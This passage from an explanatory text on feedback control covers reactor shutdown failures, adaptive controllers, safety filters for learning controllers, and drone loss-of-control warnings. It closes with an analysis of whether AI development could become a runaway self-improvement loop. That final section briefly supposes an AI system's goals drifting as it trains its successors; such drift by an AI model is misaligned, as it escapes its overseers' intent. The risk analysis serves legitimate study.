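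The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000. According to its *Issue 75*, the NRC also required plants to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting, to test safety equipment after maintenance, and to test different trip devices separately. Reactors like Salem's had to connect the shunt trip to the automatic system. NRC minutes from June 1983 record that W. Kerr questioned how adding a different kind of shutdown system would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not believe that the NRC had found and resolved the underlying causes.

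Connecting the shunt trip addressed the sticking latch, since that device had worked both times. But a company that neglects one device may neglect the other. Salem's staff would have found the fault after the first failure if they had compared two timestamps on a printout. A plant needs both the hardware and a review after each trip, because they protect against different failures.

### Chernobyl

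Salem's shutdown failed to start, but the shutdown system at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did start and probably made the accident worse. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power some of the pumps. The reactor had a positive void coefficient, so more steam meant more power. It had also been running at reduced power, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to hold the power at 200 megawatts (MW), well below the level planned for the test.

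The same rods served for normal control and for shutdown. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein uses the recorded power to estimate a final growth rate of 1.5 to 2.0 per second. If damage came at ten times the trip level, the shutdown would have had 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to act. The rods took 18 seconds to enter fully because they fitted tightly in water-filled channels. In 1.5 seconds they moved about 0.6 metres into a core 7 metres high.

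The rods could also strengthen the chain reaction when they first began to move down. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how they were built. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod moved down again, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom and strengthened the chain reaction there. The absorbing part entered at the top edge of the core, where it had little effect.

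Mercier and colleagues (2021) reproduced this reversal in a simplified simulation of nine channels, two of which held rods. Inserting the rods raised the reactivity by 0.0040 when xenon filled the upper half of the core, but lowered it by 0.0034 without the xenon. That rise is below the share of delayed neutrons, so the rods alone would probably not have destroyed the reactor within seconds. The remaining reactivity had to come from steam, and INSAG-7 reports that turning all the cooling water into steam could add four to five times the delayed neutron share. The simulation cannot give the exact value for the real core, but it shows why inserting a rod that normally shuts the reactor down could raise the reactivity in this state.

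### Operators, designers and the evidence

In 1986 Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. The advisory group largely accepted this in its first report, INSAG-1. In his lecture three years later, Stein also put much of the blame on the operators, arguing that they had switched off safety circuits that would otherwise have shut the reactor down in time. He also blamed the designers for relying on written rules against operation at low power when they could have built hardware to enforce them.

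Using new information, INSAG-7 revised the earlier account. It found that no rule had forbidden running below 700 MW, and that procedures allowed or even required the operators to disable one of the trips. That trip would have inserted the same rods, and the IAEA group concluded that it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. This undermines Stein's claim that an automatic trip would have come in time.

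The designers had also received a warning in 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the rods. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The group still judged some of the operators' actions severely. The operators had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and had left the rods in positions from which the rods could not reduce the reactivity quickly. The safe course was to stop the test. However, the operators could not easily see how much control the inserted rods still provided. The computer that calculated this was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The figure could not trigger an automatic shutdown.

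Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who directed the test and later went to prison for it, rejected even this division of blame. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that the staff pressed the shutdown button in calm conditions because the work was finished, and that the rods caused the explosion. INSAG-7 treats the rods as probably a decisive factor in a power rise that something else may have started. Dyatlov points out that the alarms for high power and rapid growth came three seconds after the staff pressed the button. He adds that operators had noticed similar signals after earlier shutdowns and dismissed them as false.

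Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the order of the recorded signals supports him. This evidence is not conclusive, since the group also considered failing pumps and broken fuel channels as possible triggers. Dyatlov argues more convincingly about the design than about his own decisions. He defends the low power as normal and permitted, but that did not make it wise to continue a test under conditions that nobody had analysed. The criticism of the design is valid whatever the trigger was, because no operator should have to know in which states the emergency button is dangerous.

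In the remaining reactors of this type, engineers later added fixed absorbers to reduce the void coefficient, made the rods faster, displayed the control margin in the control room, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. At Unit 4, operators had been able to bypass trips by connecting wires between accessible terminals.

### Decay heat and Fukushima

A shutdown can work perfectly and still leave a machine in danger. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan while Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running. The control rods entered all three cores within seconds and stopped the chain reactions, but the cores melted over the next few days.

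The radioactive fission products in the fuel were still giving off heat. A common approximation for this decay heat is

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T the time for which the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Units 2 and 3 each produced about 2,380 MW of heat at full power. After a year of operation, the formula gives:

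| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 143 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 24 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 11 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 6 MW |
| 1 month | 0.13% | 3 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After a day it is less than half a percent of full power, but that is still 11 MW, enough to boil away about 17 tonnes of water an hour. No trip can switch it off, so the cooling system has to keep working for weeks or months.

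The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high reached the site, which was designed for about 6 metres. Seawater flooded most of the generators and the switchgear, much of which stood in basements. Two air-cooled generators serving Units 2 and 4 stood in a different building and stayed dry, but they were useless because the water had flooded the electrical panels that distributed their power. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and operators used it to power cooling for Units 5 and 6.

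A calculation that treated two generators at any of the flooded units as independent would have been misleading. A flood above the level of the switchgear is almost certain to disable both, as well as a third in the same place. The event that created the need for the generators also disabled them. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but had not raised its defences by 2011.

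Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from their reactors, which kept water flowing for part of the time after the flood. Unit 3 lost this cooling on 13 March and Unit 2 on 14 March. Unit 1 had a different system, the isolation condenser, in which steam rises into a tank of water, condenses, and flows back to the reactor by gravity. This system could work without a pump as long as its valves were open.

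The operators had closed a valve shortly before the tsunami because the reactor was cooling too fast. The condenser also had a fail-safe circuit to detect a broken pipe. If the circuit lost power, it signalled the valves to close so that steam could not escape through a possible break. The flood cut that power. Investigators could not establish how far every valve closed, because the motors that moved some of them were losing power at the same time, but the condenser provided little or no cooling afterwards. Closing the valves would have been the right response to a broken pipe, but every other means of cooling was gone, and closing them isolated the one system that could still have removed the heat without a pump.

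## Limiting a controller that adapts or learns

The controllers described so far follow fixed rules, so engineers can test a loop once and rely on the result until the plant changes. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. This lets it cope with a plant that wears out or that its designers never fully understood, but the running loop may no longer be the one engineers tested. A loop can also be stable at every fixed setting but unstable when the settings change, as the playground swing showed.

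### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain how a brain learns, built an extreme example called the homeostat, which rewired itself at random. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controls an electric current. Each unit sends its current to coils that turn the other three magnets, so pushing one magnet aside moves them all. Every incoming current passes through a switch that can reverse it and a resistor that can weaken it. With some settings the magnets return to the centre, and with others they swing away from it faster and faster, which Ashby called a runaway.

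When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a rotary switch moved to another of its 25 positions. Each position gave a connection a different strength and direction, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches kept moving, one step every two or three seconds, until the magnets came back within their limits.

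An unstable arrangement drove a magnet to its limit, which triggered a switch to another arrangement, while a stable one stayed in place. No part of the machine calculated which arrangement would work. Ashby compared this to natural selection, arguing that stable arrangements tend to replace unstable ones because "the unstable tends to destroy itself".

In one test Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's connections by hand. The machine ran away, went through three more unstable settings and came to rest on the fourth. In another he tied two of its magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine found a new stable arrangement, which became unstable when he removed the fibre. Ashby also imagined an autopilot connected backwards to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aircraft. An ordinary autopilot would increase any roll until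 the aircraft crashed, but a homeostat would increase it only up to a limit and then try other connections.

The aircraft would have to survive those trials. Suppose a machine breaks at eight times the deviation at which it starts searching, the deviation doubles during each unsuccessful trial, and one arrangement in ten is stable. The machine would break after three failed trials, and the chance that the first three all fail is 0.9³, or about 73%.

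Ashby knew that his method had this weakness. The limit that starts the search has to be well short of the point of damage, and he compared a machine without such a limit to a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain and had leaned against a hot stove without noticing. Each trial must also be long enough for a good arrangement to bring the system back, but not so long that a bad one does serious harm. Even a well-chosen limit doesn't protect against a sudden change, such as a powerful spring that releases without warning at a position that looks harmless.

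The search may also take too long. Suppose that each arrangement has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that it has to be stable in N environments whose chances are independent. At ten trials a second, the average search takes

t = 0.1 × 10ᴺ seconds

Adapting to one environment takes a second and adapting to three takes about a minute and a half, but adapting to twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. Adding units to the machine has a similar effect. Ashby filled square tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, representing the connections among variables, and checked each table for stability with Hurwitz's test. With two variables, about a quarter of such systems are stable. His samples suggested that the share becomes small in large systems. He admitted that they proved little, but he advised assuming that a large system is unstable until evidence shows otherwise.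 He saw practically no chance for a homeostat with a hundred units.

His solution was to divide the machine into parts that hardly affect each other, so that each part can search separately and keep what it finds. If a single arrangement has to meet twenty conditions at once, each with a one-in-ten chance, the search takes 10²⁰ trials on average. Twenty separate parts that search at the same time, each for one condition, need about 35. The search is this much shorter only if the parts are independent.

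### Adaptive autopilots and the X-15

Aircraft engineers wanted adaptation for a practical reason. Control surfaces exert much less force in thin air than near the ground, so a fixed gain suits only part of a high, fast flight. In 1958 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published what engineers now call the MIT rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give it in a form equivalent to

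dθ/dt = −k e (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the setting that the controller adjusts, such as a gain. The error e is the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model, which describes how the aircraft should respond. The last factor measures how much the error changes when θ changes, and k sets the speed of adaptation. The rule always moves θ in the direction that should make the error smaller.

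This adds a second feedback loop around the first, and the second loop can hunt too. Suppose that the error is c(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the correct setting, and that it reaches the controller τ seconds late. The rule then becomes

dθ/dt = −kc² [θ(t − τ) − θ₀]

The method used earlier for delays shows that this settles only if kc²τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. The factor c is proportional to the size of the pilot's command, so doubling the command quadruples kc²τ. A rule that settles during gentle flying may therefore keep oscillating in a sharp manoeuvre.

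The third of the three X-15s, American rocket aircraft that together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, used a different method. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes its adaptive controller, the MH-96. The controller measured how strongly its own output oscillated at about 0.5 hertz. It lowered the gain when the oscillation passed a set level and raised it otherwise. The loop therefore always ran close to its stability limit, with very little gain margin. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. Over 65 flights, the adaptive system had only two lasting failures, each in one axis.

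On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded the X-15's controls. NASA (2015) traces it to an off-the-shelf motor in an experiment on the wing, which had worked at lower altitudes but produced electric arcs in the thin air. The aircraft drifted off its heading, was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it peaked at 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down. The MH-96 then began to oscillate with constant amplitude, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

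NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Dydek and colleagues assign the adaptive system a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and dived in a spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. But the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking early in the real flight or Adams's recovery from the spin.

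Dydek and colleagues also claim that all 200 flights would have ended safely with a modern adaptive controller, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. They chose the 80% loss themselves as something the disturbance could have caused, then designed the new controller to cope with that kind of loss. They also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller.

Decades after the accident, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed it for NASA to settle how its systems, including the adaptive one, had failed. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) stress in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. The adaptive system probably did not start the accident, since the drift and the spin came before its oscillation. But the oscillation began just after Adams had stopped the spin, when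 he needed to pull out of the dive.

### A proof that leaves something out

By the late 1960s, researchers were replacing the MIT rule with laws that they derived from Lyapunov functions. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = px + u, and suppose that the designer does not know p. The controller applies u = −θx and adjusts its gain by the rule

dθ/dt = x²

To prove that this works, let

V = x²/2 + (θ − p − 1)²/2

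Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (p − θ)x² + (θ − p − 1)x² = −x²

V never increases, whatever the value of p, so the gain stays finite and x returns to zero. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how unstable the plant is to prove that the loop settles.

But x² is never negative, so the gain can rise but never fall. If vibration in the sensor keeps the measured x swinging between −0.1 and 0.1, the average of x² is 0.005, and the gain rises by 18 in an hour although the plant needs no correction. This does no harm in the model, where any gain above p works, but delays and small lags in a real plant set an upper limit on the gain.

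Charles Rohrs and colleagues, among them Gunter Stein, showed in the early 1980s how serious this was. In their best-known example, the designer's model of the plant is dx/dt = −x + 2u, which is stable with any positive gain. The real plant also has a small lag that dies away about fifteen times faster than the motion in the model. With the lag included, the characteristic equation is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ = 0

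The loop is stable only if a₁a₂ > a₃, which here means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458θ, so the gain θ has to stay below about 17. In simulations, a small disturbance could make the gain drift slowly toward this limit while the output looked well controlled, until the loop suddenly became unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that both the MIT rule and laws based on Lyapunov functions had this weakness.

Engineers responded by changing the adaptive laws. They could stop the adaptation while the error was no larger than the expected noise, or set an upper limit on the gain. Or they could let the gain leak away:

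dθ/dt = x² − σθ

With σ = 0.001 per second, the vibration in the example holds the gain at 5. If the plant is unstable, however, the leak can let the gain fall below p during a quiet period. A deviation then grows until it drives the gain up again, and these bursts recur from time to time. A fixed upper limit on the gain avoids the bursts, but it requires the designer to know roughly which gains are safe, which adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary.

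Other remedies keep the original law and rely on command signals that move the plant enough to reveal its properties. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum had described the difficulty in 1960, which is that probing the plant also disturbs it, so a cautious controller that keeps the plant steady learns little about it.

### Simplex and the backup controller

These remedies require someone to analyse the adaptive law. Engineers can rarely do that for a large neural network, which may still fly better than any controller they can analyse. In 2023 researchers in Zurich reported that a drone with a neural network trained largely in simulation had beaten three human champions in races. Its network did not change during a race, so engineers could at least test the same controller many times. They cannot rely on such tests if a controller keeps learning in operation, because its behaviour may change after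 they test it.

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way around the problem in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In his Simplex design, a complex controller runs the plant as long as the state stays where a backup controller could still recover it. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify. If the state nears the edge of that region, a switch hands control to the backup. The proof of safety covers only the backup, the switch and the model of the plant, so it holds whatever errors the complex controller contains, and even if that controller rewrites itself completely. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

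For example, the plant dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, has the recoverable region |x| < 1, calculated as in the earlier section on unstable systems. The backup controller u = −2x, cut off at −1 and 1, returns x to zero from anywhere in that region.

Suppose the switch acts at x = 0.9 while the complex controller is pushing the wrong way with u = 1. Then x is growing at 1.9 per second and reaches 1 in 0.051 seconds. If measuring, calculating and switching take longer than that, the backup starts too late. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch has to act at x = 0.81.

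### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the commands gradually, so the system does not have to switch controllers. Let h = 0.9 − x be the distance to the upper limit. The filter requires that h shrink no faster than 2h per second, so x has to slow down as it nears the limit. Since h shrinks at the rate x + u, this means

x + u ≤ 2(0.9 − x), or u ≤ 1.8 − 3x

The filter replaces any larger command with the largest value allowed:

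| x | Largest u allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 |

A symmetric rule protects the lower limit. If a learned controller constantly commands u = 1, x approaches 0.9 but never passes it. The filter can enforce this limit because even at x = 0.9 it needs only nine-tenths of the actuator's maximum force.

From x = 1.1 the filter cannot bring the system back. The formula requires u to be at most −1.5, but the actuator can supply only −1, and

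x = 1 + 0.1 exp(t)

which reaches 2 after 2.3 seconds. The designer therefore has to make sure that the system starts inside the limit and that no disturbance pushes it out.

The guarantee also depends on having accurate values for the plant. If the true growth rate is 1.2 instead of 1, the recoverable region ends at 0.83. With a growth rate of 1, a steady push of 0.2 in the direction of the deviation would reduce the limit to 0.8. In either case, a filter set at 0.9 would let the system leave the recoverable region. Rewriting the controller does not change these values, but wear, damage or a heavier load can.

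Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, cite an experiment in which barrier functions kept a racing drone inside a virtual boundary at up to 28 metres per second. They point out that such filters usually limit a drone's position or tilt but not how fast its body and rotors turn. A disturbance to those faster motions can still put the drone in a state it cannot recover from. Including every motion requires much more computation. In one study of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), researchers only approximated the set of states from which it could recover, using many simulated flights and six state variables.

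### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

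The calculation resembles the time budget for a shutdown. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second and needs 1.5 seconds to roll level. It loses about 190 metres during the roll. It then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, following a circle with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and loses about 210 metres more. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 400 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measurements.

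Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they might switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System therefore made it wait until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. That is strong evidence for this kind of protection, but the F-16's behaviour is well known and its recovery manoeuvre is always the same, and the designer of a new learning machine may have neither advantage.

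### Critical slowing down as a warning

A barrier function needs a model of the plant, and damage can make the model wrong. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of approaching instability in the measurements alone. Near a stability limit, a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly, which ecologists and physicists call critical slowing down. In the simplest case, small random disturbances push a quantity away from its equilibrium, and it returns at a rate r. The correlation between one measurement and the next, Δt seconds later, is then

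AC1 = exp(−rΔt)

With measurements every 0.1 seconds, this lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.61 when r is 5 per second and 0.95 when r is 0.5. As r approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows in proportion to 1/r.

In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor with damaged propeller tips. With 30% damage, it consistently lost control and shot upward; with 15%, this happened only occasionally, in demanding flight; and with 10%, it followed its path almost as well as an undamaged drone. The researchers calculated AC1 from rotor speeds in 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15% damage.

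The autocorrelation (AC1) rose with the damage. When a random flight at 10% damage is paired with a random undamaged one, the damaged drone has the higher AC1 about 59% of the time. At 15% damage, it does 76% of the time. An indicator unrelated to damage would give 50%. The effect is clear across many flights, but a single reading would often mislead an operator, especially at 10% damage.

The readings also showed two asymmetries that the researchers had not designed into the drone and that a model of a symmetrical drone would have left out. Damage to the rear rotors raised AC1 more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sat toward the back. At the 15% level, damage on the left raised it more than damage on the right, and the rear left motor ran 5 °C warmer than the others.

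The preprint *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes several limits of the indicator. It does not show how close the system is to instability or identify the cause. It also needs readings from a healthy system for comparison, so a system that was already close to instability when new may lose control before AC1 rises noticeably.

If engineers know which quantity is changing, they can sometimes estimate how far the system is from instability by extending the trend. In the earlier steam engine examples, oscillations die away at 0.17 per second when K is 4 and at 0.08 when K is 5. A straight line through those two points reaches zero when K is about 5.8, close to the true limit of 6. The estimate fails if the change speeds up or if something else changes at the same time.

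Slowing down also gives no warning of a stability boundary far from the equilibrium. The plant dx/dt = x + u with its backup controller recovers quickly from small disturbances, so its autocorrelation stays low, but a sudden push to x = 1.1 still makes it run away.

### Forecasting a loss of control

In the 2026 forecasting study, Van Beers and colleagues tried to predict when a drone will lose control. They used recorded flights in which pilots had spun small quadrotors at up to 2,000 degrees per second until the drones tumbled. They counted control as lost when a drone tilted more than 90 degrees. Their program compares recent AC1 values with those from ordinary flights and those expected near instability to calculate the probability that the drone is losing control.

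To turn this into a forecast, the program runs several copies of the detector on stretches of data of different lengths. The copy with the longest stretch, 750 measurements at 500 a second, triggers at about the moment of failure. Copies with shorter stretches trigger earlier because recent data makes up a larger share of each stretch. If the 300-measurement copy triggers, the longest should follow about 450 measurements, or 0.9 seconds, later. The program shortens this forecast if the intermediate copy triggers sooner than expected.

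It detected most losses of control before they happened:

| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms on ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

On the DataCan75, the new program gave a warning before the dangerous spin had begun in only one of the 49 flights. Four neural networks from an earlier study, which shared two authors with the new one, did so in 6 to 32 flights. The new program also needed no recordings of lost control, which matters for any machine that is too expensive or dangerous to crash repeatedly for data. On the CineGo, it worked almost as well when the researchers assumed that AC1 would lie between 0.9 and 1 near failure.

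The SuperKnight5 and DamselFly were a harder test because they shot upward without the spin the researchers had tuned the program for. The researchers kept the main settings from the CineGo, but used ordinary flights of each new drone as the reference and shortened two averaging periods for the DamselFly. The program detected all eight events, so an operator could use it as an alarm, but its timing was too poor to predict when an event would happen. On the SuperKnight5, the forecasts were wrong by more than three seconds on average. Even on the DataCan75, where the average warning came 0.44 seconds ahead, the errors had a standard deviation of about half a second.

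The researchers argue that 0.44 seconds is enough for a correction, because the drone's controller updates 4,000 times a second. They have not yet shown this in flight, since the program only gives a warning. The motors also need time to change speed, and they must still have enough force to bring the drone back.

False alarms may be the larger obstacle. The table shows them in 5 of 31 ordinary flights, or 16%. If one flight in a thousand becomes unstable, that rate gives about 160 false alarms for every true one. The actual false-alarm rate could be lower, because some of these flights were unusually aggressive and the SuperKnight5's false alarm followed a worrying oscillation in its rotors. Still, an alarm with a rate near this should not force a landing. It could more sensibly slow the drone or hand control to a simpler backup, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

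## Judging whether AI development is a runaway loop

Companies that build AI systems now use them to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If better systems produce better successors, and produce them sooner, AI development could become a runaway loop. People often discuss three loops together, but each needs a separate test: AI can speed up AI research, models can learn from text that earlier models wrote, and a system's goals can drift as it learns or helps to train its successor.

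### From Good's argument to a growth model

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument shows that a positive feedback loop would exist, but not how strong it would be. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, each new machine may take longer to find the next one, even though it is better than the machine before it.

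Economists have a model that includes this difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. With S for the capability level of AI software and E for research effort, the model is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) E^λ

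Here λ is the return to research effort. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that a system twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes

(1/S) dS/dt = c S^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. In the earlier formula exp(pt), the growth rate p stayed the same. Here it changes as S grows, and each doubling of S multiplies it by 2^(λ−β). If the first doubling takes one year, the others follow like this:

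| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

AI speeds up AI research in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the top one. If the formula held indefinitely, that row would reach infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. The formula must fail before then, because hardware speed is limited and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

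Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from a study of past progress in three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The estimates behind these averages are very uncertain. Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, and in two of the three fields the 90% range for this ratio extends well below 1. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The estimates could also be too low, since most estimates of this kind leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

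### Chips, experiments and time as saturation

Automated researchers need chips as well as intelligence, because they have to train models and compare them to find out whether an idea improves training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers would have to share the same machines. Computing power would then limit the loop, just as a steam engine is limited once its valve is fully open.

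How soon this limit matters depends on how large the experiments must be. If tests on small models predict what works in large ones, researchers can run many of them on the chips they have. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They also note that a training run can take three months or more, and that adding researchers does not shorten it unless they find a more efficient way to train.

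The loop can also saturate because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve uses most of the computing power.

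More money can raise some of these limits. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips. This second loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, and it can meet resistance outside the industry. Opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A reproduction number for AI research

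Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the research loop as a stability problem. Suppose that AI capability rises slightly above its expected path. Each unit of this lead raises the productivity of later research by g, but only after a delay τ, while developers build, test and deploy the next system. Each unit also makes further progress harder, by an amount σ. If v is the speed of progress, the lead grows or shrinks as exp(st), where

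s + vσ = vg exp(−sτ)

At the border between growth and decay, s is 0 and the equation reduces to σ = g. Burtsev therefore defines a reproduction number, R = g/σ, similar to the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. A small lead grows from one generation of AI systems to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

Neither v nor τ affects this threshold. In this model, a company can speed up its progress by buying more chips or hiring more people without changing R, so a steep rise in test scores does not prove a runaway. A loop with R just above 1 may look like ordinary progress for a long time.

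The delay does limit how fast a lead can grow, since s cannot exceed ln R/τ however quickly research proceeds. With R = 1.5 and half a year between generations, this limit is 0.81 per year, so the lead takes at least ten months to double. Here the delay slows the growth itself, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor, whereas in the unstable plants of earlier sections it made control harder by delaying the correction.

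Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have R = 0.7 for their own gains, and each gain at one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. If both gain the same amount at the same time, each will gain 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times that amount in the next round. The pair is unstable even though each company would be stable alone, so a regulator who examined them separately would miss the instability.

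Burtsev also shows that a runaway phase can end by itself. As research nears the limit of what a given approach can achieve, σ rises and R falls below 1, until a new approach moves the limit. He chose the values in his scenarios for illustration and has no measurements of g or σ.

### The evidence from 2026

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement", a term that Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI systems to their successors, others only for growth that keeps accelerating, and others for research that no longer needs humans. Feedback in the first, weakest sense clearly exists already, as it did when engineers used computers to design better computer chips.

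Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: would progress keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing? In their model it would if

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

The product of these three factors is a loop gain, as in Nyquist's test, and the loop runs away if it exceeds 1. The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It sets the first factor, the return to research, at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5. For a runaway, the middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

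Their comparison uses the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was uncertain. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

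The result reverses if software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite. If research resources still triple, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. The calculation shows which quantities to measure, but it cannot yet settle the question. The survey figure is also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that a survey in the report showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

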